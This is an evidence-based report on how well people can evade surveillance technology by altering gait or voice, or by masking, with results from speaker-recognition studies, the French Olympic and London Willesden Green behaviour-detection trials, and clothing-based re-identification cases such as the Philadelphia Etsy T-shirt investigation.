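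Forensic gait analysts compare recordings by eye for criminal cases. One analyst, Kelly, says in Blue Line's *The tell tale steps* that criminals who try to conceal their gait have "no place to hide". The example is suspects who wore different clothes, which is not really the same as changing how they walk. Analysts also see only cases in which police have already found a suspect, so they would rarely learn of a disguise that worked.

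Gait analysts make many mistakes even when people don't disguise their walk. Van Mastrigt and colleagues describe a test in which experienced analysts had to decide which of five recorded "suspects", if any, matched a target. They were right 71% of the time, and did worse when the camera angles differed. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Code of Practice for Forensic Gait Analysis* (2020), which applies in England and Wales, warns that gait features on their own cannot identify a person from an open population. Courts may still hear gait evidence alongside other evidence.

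### A stone in the shoe

A popular tip is to put a stone in one shoe, which should produce a limp without acting. No published study appears to have tested this, or any other deliberate change of walk, on a current video system.

The closest evidence on putting a stone in one's shoe is a University of Southampton experiment in which people walked through a tunnel with 12 cameras while wearing different shoes, clothes and even padding. According to SecureIDNews' *Gait biometrics enable identification and authentication*, flip-flops were the only shoes that confused the system. The article gives no error rates, and unlike a stone, flip-flops change the visible shape of the foot.

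A stone in one shoe would probably make the wearer spend less time on that foot and perhaps take shorter steps. It would not change their height, build or clothes, so it should do more against software that relies on movement than against software that relies on the body's outline. A long, loose coat is more likely to work against current silhouette systems, because tests have at least shown that changing clothes reduces accuracy. The two together might work better than either alone. Systems that combine gait with the face and body shape would still have other evidence to use.

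Walking speed is less painful to change. Van Mastrigt and colleagues describe it as a major influence on gait, since people bend their hips and knees more as they speed up. In laboratory measurements at a steady speed, joint angles vary by about 1 to 3 degrees within one person and by about 2 to 8 degrees between people. A moderate change in movement can therefore be as large as the difference between two people. Such a change could mislead a system that relies on joint angles, but it leaves the proportions of the walker's outline largely unchanged.

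### Gait recognition in Chinese cities

The best-known claims about deployed gait recognition come from Watrix, a Chinese company. Inquirer Technology's *Chinese 'gait recognition' tech IDs people by how they walk* (2018), an Associated Press report, said police in Beijing and Shanghai were already using the technology. South China Morning Post's *Chinese police test gait-recognition technology from AI start-up Watrix* instead described trials in Beijing, Shanghai and Chongqing. Its source was the company's chief executive, Huang Yongzhen, who also said Watrix was helping police track suspects from a robbery scene.

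Given these reports, some police probably use gait recognition, but they may not routinely identify passers-by with it. No independent audit, purchase record or count of people identified appears to be public. Van Mastrigt and colleagues knew of no criminal case that had used a fully automated gait method by 2018, although their survey covered European practice. The *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* still describes the scientific basis of forensic gait analysis as debated.

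Watrix claimed accuracy of up to 96% and a range of up to 50 metres, according to Biometric Update's *Chinese police using Watrix gait biometrics as company plans major funding round*. Published results from the time suggest how a company could reach such accuracy. GaitSet scored 95% on CASIA-B for people walking normally, but 37% on Gait3D. Huang Yongzhen is also a co-author of *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition*, which came years after the sales claim. Its 76% on Gait3D is a more realistic guide to accuracy on uncontrolled footage.

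He also told the Associated Press that limping, splaying the feet or hunching over would not fool the system, because it analyses the whole body. The Taipei Times (2018) printed the claim without test results. The claim is plausible for a system that uses body shape, but hunching could have more effect than a limp because it changes the body's outline as well as its movement.

The gallery is a bigger obstacle for operators. Police have millions of custody photographs but few recordings of how people walk, and Huang acknowledged that his company's database covered only people with a "prior gait record". *GaitFace* (2026), a collection of long-range video, uses ordinary surveillance footage as its gallery because recording people's walks in high quality beforehand is impractical. Most people in most cities therefore probably have no recording of their walk linked to their name. Gait recognition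 is more useful for checking whether a known suspect appears in other footage than for identifying a stranger.

### Keeping up an altered walk

Richardson and Johnston's volunteers crossed a room eight times in disguise, taking about six seconds each time. No study appears to have measured how long people can keep up an altered walk on a real journey, while watching traffic, climbing stairs or running for a bus. A person concentrating on a limp is likely to forget it, and one lapse in front of a camera may be enough to identify them. A stone in the shoe needs no concentration, but the wearer may adjust to it or take it out.

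If the wearer limps everywhere, software or a detective can use the limp to follow them from one camera to the next. The limp therefore helps the wearer only if the operator has no other recording of it. An unusual walk is also stronger evidence than an ordinary one. Suppose one pedestrian in 200 limps in a certain way. Finding that limp in two recordings is then about 200 times as likely if they show the same person, who always limps, as if they show two people chosen at random. Van Mastrigt and colleagues report that an analyst recorded the gait features of 1,007 pedestrians in Britain to estimate such frequencies.

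People nearby may notice that the walk is faked. Richardson and Johnston cite experiments from 1983 in which viewers could tell when actors were imitating the walk of the opposite sex. They argue that a faked limp reproduces only some details of a real one. However, viewers in an experiment pay closer attention than most people in a street, where injuries, age, pregnancy and drink make unusual walks common. Guards may pay little attention to a slight limp, though software that looks for unusual movement could still flag a more theatrical one.

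## Disguising the voice

Researchers have tested voice disguise much more directly than altered walking. They have asked people to whisper, squeak, hold their noses and put on accents, then run the recordings through speaker recognition software. Most of these tests used clean recordings of no more than a few dozen people, and the software has improved a great deal since the older tests.

### From speech to a template

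Speaker recognition software cuts a recording into frames of about 25 milliseconds and measures how much energy each frame has in different frequency bands. These measurements depend on the vocal folds, whose vibration sets the pitch, and on the shape of the throat, mouth and nose, which strengthens some frequencies and weakens others.

Older systems described the spread of these measurements with a statistical model. In newer ones, a neural network summarises the frames over the whole recording to produce the template. ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used network, makes templates of 192 numbers. *FROST-EMA* (Hopponen, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2025) tested it on false accents.

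The voice template summarises the whole recording, so a disguise that changes every sound should alter the template more than one that changes a few. Whispering stops the vocal folds vibrating throughout, while a false accent mainly affects certain vowels and consonants.

### The equal error rate

The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false matches are equally frequent. Guessing gives a rate of 50%. The measure is convenient for comparing disguises, but researchers can find this threshold only because they know who is speaking in each disguised recording. An operator has to choose a threshold beforehand, probably using normal speech.

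For *A Study of Intentional Voice Modifications for Evading Automatic Speaker Recognition* (2006), Kajarekar, Bratt and colleagues recorded 32 Americans in simulated phone conversations and let them choose their own disguises. Most changed their pitch or put on an accent. Disguise raised the equal error rate from 0.05% to 7.5%. But when the researchers kept the threshold they had set on normal voices, the software missed 39% of the disguised speakers and made no false matches. The equal error rate can therefore greatly understate how well a disguise works against an operator who isn't expecting one.

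An operator who suspects a disguise can lower the threshold for a match. In the same experiment, this cut the misses to 7%, but the software wrongly matched 8% of strangers. That error rate might be acceptable when police have three suspects, but not when they are searching thousands of voices. Software may also be able to detect a disguise. In a summary published by the Acoustical Society of America (2013), researchers report a measure of vowel sounds that distinguished disguised voices from natural ones 92% of the time, compared with 56% for human listeners, who did little better than guessing.

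### Whispers, high voices and accents

*Effect of deliberate and non-deliberate natural voice disguise on speaker recognition performance* (Staroniewicz, 2021) provides the broadest comparison of individual disguises. Sixteen Polish speakers read sentences normally and in eight disguised voices. The study used an older, statistical type of speaker recognition software.

| Voice | Equal error rate (%) |
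|---|---|
| Normal | 0 |
| Slower | 6 |
| Lower pitch | 7 |
| Faster | 10 |
| Clenched jaws | 15 |
| Pinched nose | 17 |
| American accent | 19 |
| Whisper | 38 |
| Higher pitch | 58 |

The software did worse than guessing when speakers raised their pitch. Lowering it had much less effect, probably because, as Staroniewicz points out, people can raise their pitch much further than they can lower it.

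Trying to sound older or younger also works quite well. In *On the limits of automatic speaker verification* (González Hautamäki, Hautamäki and Kinnunen, 2019), 60 Finnish speakers read sentences in their normal voices, as an old person and as a child. Not all of them convinced listeners, but when they imitated an old person, the equal error rate of the better of two systems rose from under 2% to 17% for women and 15% for men. When they imitated a child, it rose to 18% for women and 25% for men. Of the features measured, the change in pitch best explained the lower match scores, although neither system measured pitch directly.

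A more controlled experiment suggests that high pitch may not be the only change that defeats the software. In *Automatic speaker recognition with variation across vocal conditions* (2023), Hughes, Wormald and colleagues recorded six male phoneticians reading the same text in 17 voices. They tested a neural system designed for forensic work, using an error score that reaches 1 when the output is no longer useful for telling speakers apart. Compared with a normal voice, whispering, high pitch and a lowered larynx pushed the score above 1. Pinching the nose or holding a pen between the teeth put it between 0.5 and 1. Accents, low pitch and fast speech had less effect.

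The phonetician whose high voice reduced the system's performance most had also raised his larynx, which shortens the vocal tract and changes its resonances. Others tried to raise only their pitch, which Hughes and colleagues suggest may have little effect. A high voice could therefore work well for one person and badly for another, and neither would know. Part of the drop in performance was also because the researchers had calibrated the system only on normal voices. An operator who also calibrated it on whispers would probably get better results.

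### Tests on newer neural systems

Three recent experiments used the ECAPA-TDNN network from the same open-source toolkit, SpeechBrain, which makes their results easier to compare.

| Disguise | Speakers tested | Normal voice, equal error rate (%) | Disguised voice, equal error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False foreign accent, women | 8 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| False foreign accent, men | 10 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
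| Whisper | about 11 | 0.4 | 10.5 |
| Voices produced by voice teachers | 3 | 1.3 (other speakers) | 29.0 |

The accent results come from the experiment by Hopponen and colleagues, in which Finnish and Russian speakers imitated each other's accents while speaking their own language. They had sensors glued to their tongues, which made them lisp and may explain the fairly high error rates for their normal voices. Imitating an accent hardly changed the error rates. Together with the phoneticians' results, this suggests that the 19% for an American accent on the older system is no longer a good guide to how well an accent works.

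Whispering still makes a speaker much harder for software to recognize, but less so than it used to. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with Whispered Speech via Post-Processing* (Golębiowska and Syga, 2026) compared several generations of neural networks on the same recordings. When matching whispers against normal speech, an older network had an equal error rate of 27%, while the best newer one, ReDimNet-B6, had 6.8%, compared with 0.1% for normal speech. Further training on whispers lowered ReDimNet-B6's error rate for whispers to 5.3%.

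Software could often link two calls from someone who always whispers, since ReDimNet-B6's equal error rate was only 2.3% when both recordings were whispered. At the same relative level, background noise generally harmed speaker recognition more for whispers than for normal speech, but it also makes a whisper harder to understand.

In *Speech After Gender*, Netzorg, Cote and colleagues (2024) recorded three teachers who help transgender people change their voices. Each teacher produced 25 or 27 voices by varying pitch, resonance and vocal "weight", roughly how buzzy or heavy a voice sounds. Another current network had an equal error rate of 22%, somewhat better than SpeechBrain's. With only three speakers, these figures are weak evidence of how often other trained people would succeed. The test also compared the altered voices with one another, so some pairs differed more than a disguised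 voice would from its owner's normal one.

Whispering still works better than an accent, but current systems make far fewer errors than the older software did. The results for high pitch and feigned age come from systems of 2021 or earlier, so newer software probably resists those disguises better too. How much better is uncertain, because improvements on whispers may not carry over to disguises that change the shape of the vocal tract.

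### Human listeners

People are often worse than software at recognising a disguised stranger. Kajarekar and colleagues asked 25 listeners to judge whether pairs of recordings came from the same person. The software did about as well as the better listeners on normal voices, but very few listeners matched it on disguised ones. Both had only five to 20 seconds of speech from each recording, much less than in the main experiment.

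However, software and people can fail on different disguises. Forty people later listened to recordings from the collection used in the Polish experiment. They were wrong about 15% of whispered pairs and 26% of high-pitched ones, the two disguises that caused the most errors in the software. They did worst when speakers clenched their jaws, getting 42% of pairs wrong. A whisper that gets past software may not fool a detective who listens to the recording.

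In the experiment with voice teachers, six untrained listeners were right 59% of the time, and the teachers were right 63% of the time when judging each other's voices. The two networks scored about 78%, but that overstates their advantage. In half of the listeners' pairs, both voices belonged to the same person, while the networks judged every possible pair, about two-thirds of which came from different people. A program that always answered "different" would have scored about 67% on the networks' pairs. When one teacher's two voices were very different, the networks almost always took them for two people.

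### Speaking through a mask

A mask muffles speech, especially at high frequencies, and may restrict the jaw. González Hautamäki and colleagues cite earlier tests in which handkerchiefs and face coverings made speaker recognition less accurate, but they give no error rates. An ordinary cloth or surgical mask leaves the pitch and most of the vocal tract unchanged, so it probably disguises the voice less than whispering does. Many of the experiments described above would not show a mask's effect, and Kajarekar and colleagues told their speakers not to block their mouths.

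### Compared with anonymisation software

Unaided disguise can be compared with software that replaces a speaker's voice. The software isn't a low-tech countermeasure, since a computer has to process the speech before anyone else receives it. The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a research competition, tests such software against an attacker who has a copy of it and retrains the recognition system on the software's output.

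*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the equal error rate in the 2024 challenge was 4.6% for unprotected speech. Six of the 36 entries raised it to 40% or more. The best entry transcribed the speech and had a synthetic voice read it out, which raised the rate to 49.5%, almost the same as guessing. A second competition then invited teams to build better attackers. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that they cut the equal error rates of seven anonymisation systems by 25% to 44%, though the best systems' rates stayed above 25%. The system that had scored 49.5% was not among the seven.

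An unaided speaker usually gets much less protection than good anonymisation software provides, even against a weaker attacker. Whispering produced error rates of only 5% to 7% with the best recent network. Feigning a child's voice produced rates of 18% to 25% with the 2019 neural system, which may look close to what good software achieves, but nobody had retrained that system on feigned voices. According to *LiveAnon* (2026), the 2026 challenge uses a stronger attacker, so error rates from 2024 and 2026 are not directly comparable.

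### Where operators use voice identification

Speaker recognition is increasingly used to produce evidence for forensic voice comparisons (Harrington, Hughes and Harrison, 2025, *Variability in performance across four generations of automatic speaker recognition systems*). According to *Speaker Identification in Whisper*, whispering is one of the easiest ways to disguise a voice and appears frequently in forensic cases.

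Harrington and colleagues took a program widely used in this work and tested it on mobile phone calls by 48 British men who were not disguising their voices. The equal error rate was 45% with the oldest type of model, 24% with the next and 3% with an early neural network. It rose to 7% with ECAPA-TDNN, a newer network, perhaps because that network gains less from telephone sound. Eight of the men each had one call that matched his other calls poorly. Possible causes included background noise, distance from the microphone and a louder or more varied voice.

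González Hautamäki and colleagues also mention monitoring phone calls and searching the internet for a particular voice. Prison telephone systems are well suited to call monitoring because callers speak close to the microphone, often for several minutes, and the prison knows who its inmates are. A prisoner would have to disguise their voice on every call and in any recording the prison made to create the voice template.

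A state voice database covers more people, but its size makes false matches a serious problem. At a false match rate of 3%, comparing one recording with a million stored voices would produce about 30,000 false matches. Avoiding them would require a stricter threshold, which would make disguise more effective, as it does with masked faces.

Identifying a speaker in a crowd is harder still, because voices overlap, the microphone may be far away, and each person may speak only briefly. When Kajarekar and colleagues cut their clean recordings to five seconds, the equal error rate for normal voices rose from 0.05% to 22%. None of the experiments described here tried to identify people in a crowd or at a protest, so their error rates are poor evidence of how well a microphone in the street could identify speakers. A protester who gives an interview or posts a video is probably much easier to identify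 by voice than one chanting with a thousand others.

### The words themselves

Disguising a voice does not hide the speaker's choice of words. Aggazzotti and Smith (2025), in *A stylometric analysis of speaker attribution from speech transcripts*, adapted methods for identifying who wrote a text. Their software compares features such as words, characters and sentences in two transcripts to estimate whether the same person was speaking. It uses no audio, so whispering or using a synthetic voice makes no difference unless it also changes what the person says.

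Mistakes in automatic transcription may not protect the speaker either. *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (2025) tested transcripts with error rates above 90% and found that the software's accuracy at identifying speakers did not fall significantly, because it could still use the length of each utterance. This clue would be less useful if someone's utterances were short on one occasion and long on another.

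The risk grows with the amount of speech, because a long interview gives software many more verbal habits to compare than a one-line threat does. The operator also needs other speech or writing by the same person for comparison. *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio* (2025) proposes having a language model paraphrase what people say, which again requires a computer. A phone call made in a disguised voice also leaves call records and perhaps the phone's location.

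## Avoiding detection of behaviour

Behaviour detection software alerts staff to events the operator has chosen in advance, such as a person entering a tunnel, a crowd forming or a bag left alone. Because the software is not matching particular people, a mask or a faked limp does not prevent the alert.

The software first finds people and objects in the picture. Staff mark out a zone in the camera's view and set a limit, such as a number of people or minutes, and the software sends an alert when something in the zone exceeds it. Clothing that hides its wearer from a person detector might prevent some alerts and cause others. In a French trial, the software sometimes reported a bag as abandoned because it failed to detect the owner, who was sitting down or wearing clothes the colour of the floor.

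Hiding one's identity may still help after an alert, because staff can follow the person by eye from camera to camera.

### The trial at the Paris Olympics

In 2023 France authorised a trial of this software at large sporting and cultural events. Midy (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles*, lists eight events the software could detect: abandoned objects, weapons, movement in the wrong direction, entry to a forbidden zone, a person on the ground after a fall, crowd movements, overcrowding and fire. The law ruled out face recognition and any other use of biometric data.

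The Paris police, the railway company SNCF, the Paris transport company RATP and the city of Cannes took part. An official committee reported on the results in the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The RATP's figures for the Olympic Games are among the most complete:

| Event | Correct alerts | False alerts | False, as a share of alerts | Alerts useful to staff |
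|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to a forbidden zone | 1,222 | 324 | 21% | 11 |
| Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 78% | 2 |
| Overcrowding | 305 | 41 | 12% | 1 |

These percentages are shares of alerts, so they can't be compared with the false alert rates for face recognition, which are shares of people.

Many intrusion errors came from perspective. In a flat picture, a person standing on a platform can appear to have their head and chest over the track. At an outdoor site east of Paris, moving branches, animals and insects also set off alerts.

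Abandoned objects were harder to detect. During the Games the SNCF received 270 alerts for them, of which 168 were false, mostly because the software mistook station furniture for luggage. Another 81 were for cleaning equipment, which was unattended but not a concern. That left 21 relevant alerts, or 8%. The software also mistook seated or motionless people, particularly homeless people, for objects.

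The system was worst at detecting fires and falls. It mistook car headlights and illuminated signs for flames, and in Cannes it once reported a pavement as a person lying on the ground.

Even correct alerts rarely led to action. The RATP passed only 14 of its 1,569 correct alerts to its security control room. At the Cannes film festival, the software raised 37,194 alarms, and none of the 25,639 that staff dealt with required anyone to go and look. Results in Cannes improved later in the year, after staff and the supplier adjusted the settings, but the only alert that sent officers out was for a blunt sword someone had won at a funfair.

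The Comité d'évaluation attributes the low number of interventions partly to the exceptional police presence, since officers there would have noticed most problems anyway. The software might be more useful at a quiet site with few staff, where the committee saw some value in it.

### Missed or evaded?

None of these figures shows how many events the software missed. To find out, staff would have had to watch all the video or stage events in front of the cameras. The Comité d'évaluation wanted operators to stage intrusions and leave objects behind, but the operators rarely measured misses. In one case the software had detected two police patrols entering a zone, and no one checked whether it had missed others until the committee asked. The check found no others.

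As with face recognition, without a miss rate nobody can tell whether someone who set off no alert evaded the software or would have been missed anyway. Settings and camera positions can also prevent alerts when nobody has evaded the software. The RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that the software reported none during the Games. Operators often counted a crowd as too dense only if it had more than ten people, packed at more than five per square metre. When overcrowding caused difficulties at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, none of the cameras set up to detect overcrowding had it in view.

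The software also worked less well at night, and a dense crowd could conceal someone inside a forbidden zone. Operators had adjusted the system in fine weather, and some had to switch off cameras when it rained heavily at the start of the Games. Neither the French operators nor the London one described below appears to have tested its system against people deliberately trying to avoid an alert.

### From a trial to 2030

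The French trial ended in March 2025. Parliament tried to extend it through a bill on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck out the clause as unrelated to the rest of the bill, according to La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group. A law for the 2030 Winter Olympics then revived the trial until the end of 2027.

In 2026 a wider security law extended it again, to 2030. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that police can now also use the software around buildings and public places that the government considers especially exposed to terrorism or serious violence. Authorisations there can last three months and be renewed while the threat persists. The group opposes the technology and calls this a strategy of small steps.

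The government explained in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N° 907* (2026) that it wanted to test the software more often and in more varied settings, including political events such as international summits. There was a case for more testing, since the Sénat, the upper house, had found the Olympic results too patchy to justify either keeping the system permanently or abandoning it. But more use will not settle whether to keep the system unless operators also start counting the events they miss.

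### A year at Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL) tried a broader system at Willesden Green Underground station from October 2022 to September 2023. *Smart Stations*, TfL's review of the trial, describes software that analysed pictures from cameras about 20 years old. The software produced more than 44,000 alerts, including some triggered by staff acting out incidents to train and test it. About 19,000 went to station supervisors, an average of 55 a day.

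Supervisors could mark an alert as valid or invalid, but the review counts alerts by type and does not calculate an error rate from these judgements. It reports that the software could not tell an unfolded folding bicycle from an ordinary one, or an e-scooter from a child's scooter, so the team switched those alerts off. The software also flagged parents and children who went through the ticket gates together as fare dodgers, until the team excluded people shorter than the gate.

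Fare evasion accounted for over 26,000 alerts at TfL. The team watched hours of recordings, noted incidents the software had missed and used them to retrain it, after which alerts increased greatly. Many fare dodgers had therefore escaped detection at first because the software was poor, rather than because of their own technique.

TfL's handling of fare evasion also shows how behaviour detection can turn into identification. TfL blurred every face at first, but in the second half of the trial it unblurred the faces of people flagged for fare evasion so that staff could recognise repeat offenders. At that stage a mask could have protected someone's identity, though station staff sent in too few reports to build a case against anyone.

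### Shoplifting

Some shops use software that looks for movements suggesting theft and sends the video to the shopkeeper, who decides what to do. According to La Quadrature du Net, France's highest administrative court and its data protection authority have both found such software unlawful, yet many French shops still use it.

Midy, the member of parliament behind a bill to legalise AI detection of behaviour, proposed a trial with an evaluation committee like the one for the Olympics. The text that the Assemblée nationale adopted covers "predetermined" events that may reveal a risk of theft. The bill has since stalled. Negotiators from the two houses also kept its contents out of the 2026 security law, so the evaluation has not taken place.

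When stock disappears without an alert, an observer cannot tell whether the thief hid the movement or the software failed to recognise it. An evaluation would therefore need staged thefts as well as a count of alerts.

### Emotion recognition

People can check a video and agree on whether someone ran across a railway line, but anger is not visible in the same way. Emotion recognition software infers a feeling from the face, or sometimes the voice or posture. Evading it only makes sense if what it measures is a reliable sign of the feeling.

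The evidence that facial expressions reliably reveal emotion is poor. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a research review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But expressions varied widely between cultures, situations and individuals, and a scowl often had nothing to do with emotion.

Suppose a camera watches 1,000 passengers, 20 of whom are angry, and six of those 20 scowl. Of the other 980, 49 scowl because they are concentrating or have the sun in their eyes. Software that recognised scowls perfectly would flag 55 people, only six of them angry, and would miss 14 angry people who were not trying to hide anything.

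If the six angry scowlers then put on a neutral face, the software would flag 49 people, none of them angry. A posed expression can change the output easily because the software measures expressions. It would classify the six people's expressions correctly but their emotions incorrectly, as it already did for the 49. Posing successfully therefore defeats the label, which was not good evidence of mood even without posing.

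Measuring the error rate in a real station would be very difficult, because the tester would need to know what each passer-by felt. TfL had a related problem with detecting aggression. It could not get the training data it needed, so it had the software detect raised arms, which it described as common in aggressive acts. The software produced 66 alerts in a period when staff reported no workplace violence. Raised arms are at least visible, and TfL found that staff who felt threatened could also raise their arms to call for help. But because the software detected raised arms rather than aggression, an aggressive person who kept their arms down would not have evaded an aggression detector.

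### When evasion means doing as one is told

The surest way to avoid a behaviour-detection alert is not to engage in the behaviour that triggers it, whereas a person who successfully hides their face can still go where they like.

Twenty people who want to hold a vigil in a square can do so as planned under the French density setting described above. That setting is meant to detect dangerous crushes, so they would cause an alert only if they squeezed into less than four square metres.

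Suppose the operator changes the rule to flag any group of ten or more who stay in one part of the square for 15 minutes. The 20 people planning the vigil can avoid an alert if only nine of them come, if they stand too far apart to form a group, or if they all leave after 14 minutes. Each of these defeats the software but spoils the vigil. The operator's records would show no gathering, just as they would if nobody had wanted to hold one. If the worry about surveillance is that people will stop meeting, this countermeasure causes that harm even if it avoids detection every time.

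Much of what these systems flag, including most of the eight events on the French list, does not seem to be a freedom worth protecting. Nobody has a right to walk into a railway tunnel, start a fire in a station or take goods without paying, and a traveller who keeps hold of a suitcase because of the cameras has lost nothing of value. The Comité d'évaluation also found no evidence that the trial had deterred people from moving around, though research on people who avoid lawful activities because they are watched covers much more than one trial.

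The argument that people can avoid alerts by obeying the rules is weaker when the flagged act is lawful and only a possible sign of something else. At Willesden Green, anyone who stayed in the ticket hall for more than 15 minutes counted as loitering. TfL set its time limits with safeguarding staff, partly to prevent suicides, which is a good reason for staff to check on a passenger. But the same rule flags a person waiting for a late friend. The system also sent alerts about rough sleepers and beggars at the entrances, who could avoid them only by going somewhere else. Obeying the rules does not guarantee that the alerts stop, either. The French software mistook homeless people for abandoned luggage when they were only sitting still.

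The problem is limited while the software detects only a few kinds of event, but operators have already asked for more. RATP staff told the Comité d'évaluation that they would like to detect fights and unlicensed street vendors. Paris police staff suggested using the software at demonstrations, for example to detect when a march suddenly changes direction, which marchers could avoid only by keeping to the route the police expected.

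## Identification by clothing, phones and other traces

Behaviour detection can leave police with a recording of someone they cannot name. If that person's face is covered, investigators can still use clothes, tattoos, cars, phones and companions to identify them.

### A T-shirt in Philadelphia

On 30 May 2020, during protests over the killing of George Floyd, a woman set fire to two police vehicles beside Philadelphia's City Hall. An FBI agent watched a live feed from a news helicopter that day. Sophos, a security company, reports that his affidavit described a white woman in a blue T-shirt, jeans and black boots, with a brown and green backpack, grey gloves and a multicoloured mask. The television station 6abc reports that she also wore goggles. A mask and goggles together should defeat most face recognition.

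Agents then went through more than 500 photographs from Instagram and other sites, according to Blaze Media's *FBI used an Etsy T-shirt review to track down woman*. Torres (2020) reported in *Woman accused of torching police cars tracked down through Etsy, LinkedIn* that some showed a peace-sign tattoo and the slogan on her shirt, "Keep the immigrants deport the racists". The agents found the shirt on Etsy, an online marketplace, where a buyer had left a five-star review. The Arlington Cardinal reports that the reviewer's username led them to Poshmark, a site for trading clothes. From there they reached a LinkedIn page and then the home of Lore Elisabeth Blumenthal, a massage therapist, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020). She appeared in court 17 days after the fires.

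Sophos notes that the affidavit did not mention a search of face databases, and the press accounts describe no picture of her bare face from that day. The tattoo on her uncovered forearm helped confirm the lead from her shirt.

A rough calculation shows why the two clues were much stronger together. Suppose 20 people around Philadelphia had bought the shirt, and one person in 500 has a peace sign tattooed on the forearm. The chance that any of the other 19 buyers has the tattoo is about 4%. But people who buy political T-shirts may be more likely than most to have one. If one buyer in 50 does, the chance rises to 32%, and investigators would need more evidence.

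No trial tested the FBI's account. The Department of Justice's *Philadelphia Woman Sentenced 2 ½ Years in Prison After Pleading Guilty* (2022) reports that Blumenthal pleaded guilty to obstructing law enforcement during a civil disorder rather than arson. An affidavit also only has to justify a charge, so it may omit some of what investigators tried.

A man who burned a Chicago police vehicle on the same day while wearing a "Joker" mask also went to prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Chicago Man Sentenced to Nearly Three Years in Federal Prison*. Cases like these come to light because police solved them, and nobody appears to have counted the masked people whom investigators tried and failed to trace.

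### Finding the same person on another camera

The FBI agents compared clothes by eye. Re-identification software searches other footage for the same person without using a name. It isolates each person in the video, turns the whole figure into a template and ranks figures from other cameras by similarity. Detectives could use it to follow a masked suspect back to a moment before the mask went on, or forward to a car or a front door.

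Many models rely heavily on clothing, so researchers test them on datasets in which people change clothes. Yao, Nazarovs and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification*, combined face models with models of the whole body or gait. The table gives percentages, and its last column comes from a harder test in which the software also had to reject strangers and could wrongly match at most 1% of them.

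| Collection | People in the test | Right person first, face alone | Right person first, combined | Missed when rejecting strangers, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCVID | 151 | 94 | 95 | 9 |
| LTCC | 75 | 19 | 81 | 31 |
| MEVID | 54 | 25 | 71 | 49 |

Faces are evidently clear in CCVID and mostly useless in the other two datasets. In MEVID, a single body model ranked the right person first 70% of the time, so the face added almost nothing. A mask would have made little difference to people in that footage, because the software was already identifying them without their faces.

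These figures probably overstate how well the software copes with a change of clothes. Yao and colleagues searched the full gallery, which can include pictures of the same person in the same outfit. The tests were small, and the 49% varied widely depending on who was in the gallery. The 1% false-match rate allowed for strangers is about 60 times the rate the National Physical Laboratory measured for police face recognition, so a live system would miss many more people than the table suggests. The software is better suited to giving a detective a short list to check than to identifying people live.

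### Searching for a red jacket and a grey backpack

Police can also search video by typing a description, such as "red jacket, grey backpack". A vision-language model converts the description and the image of each person in the video into lists of numbers. Developers train the model on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists. The search then ranks each person by how close their image's list is to the description's.

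The best method tested in *Towards Robust Text-to-Image Person Retrieval* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranked the right person first in 79%, 74% and 71% of searches on three standard collections, and in the top ten in 89% to 95%. Methods from 2022 ranked the right person first in about 65% of searches on the first collection.

Yuan and colleagues found that descriptions with the same meaning, such as "a man wearing a blue jacket" and "a man with a blue jacket", can still produce noticeably different lists of numbers. They had language models rewrite each description several ways and averaged the results, which improved accuracy by up to three percentage points.

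A search system can also question the witness. *Interactive Person Retrieval with On-the-Fly Visual Feedback* (Qian, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a system that shows the witness a likely match, asks how the person they saw was different, and then asks about another detail. In a test with 1,508 people, the system ranked the right person first 62% of the time using the first description alone, and 80% of the time after two rounds of questions. After those two rounds, the right person was in the top ten 97% of the time. A language model played the witness and could consult a detailed description. A detective describing a figure on a screen can check details in a similar way, but someone who saw a stranger run past has to rely on memory.

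American police already search for people by clothing. Flock, whose cameras read number plates, also advertises searches such as "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat", according to BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds of police searches for people rather than vehicles, including one for a "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some mentioned race, tattoos or signs of political affiliation. The records don't show how often the tool finds the right person, and no accuracy figures for it appear to be public.

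A description also fits more people in a city than in a test. If one person in 50 wears a red jacket and one in 20 carries a grey backpack, about 20 people in a crowd of 20,000 will have both by chance. Rarer items narrow the search much faster, so a mask is a useful search term on a street where hardly anyone covers their face.

### Recognition from hundreds of metres away

Re-identification usually links pictures from ordinary cameras. IARPA, the American intelligence research agency, wants to identify people by name from much further away. Its Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range (BRIAR) programme covers distances of 300 metres or more, blur from moving air, and steep views from towers and drones, according to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025).

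In *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025) describe FarSight, a system built for the programme that combines face, gait and body shape. They tested it on video of 424 people, filmed from up to a kilometre away or from raised cameras and drones. Each search covered a gallery of about 880 people. The table compares clips in which the face was visible with clips in which it was hidden, too small or otherwise unusable. When the system had to reject people who weren't in the gallery, it was allowed to wrongly match 1% of them, as in the re-identification tests.

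| What the system used | Right person in first 20, face visible (%) | Right person in first 20, face unusable (%) | Missed when rejecting strangers, face visible (%) | Missed when rejecting strangers, face unusable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 80 | 43 | 57 | 83 |
| Gait | 93 | 91 | 76 | 78 |
| Body shape | 83 | 79 | 83 | 87 |
| All three | 96 | 91 | 45 | 69 |

Without the face, the combined system's miss rate rose from 45% to 69%, so covering the face would still help someone avoid an automatic alert at long range. It would help much less against an analyst looking through 20 candidates, since the right person was among them 91% of the time. For an earlier version of FarSight, that figure was only 62%.

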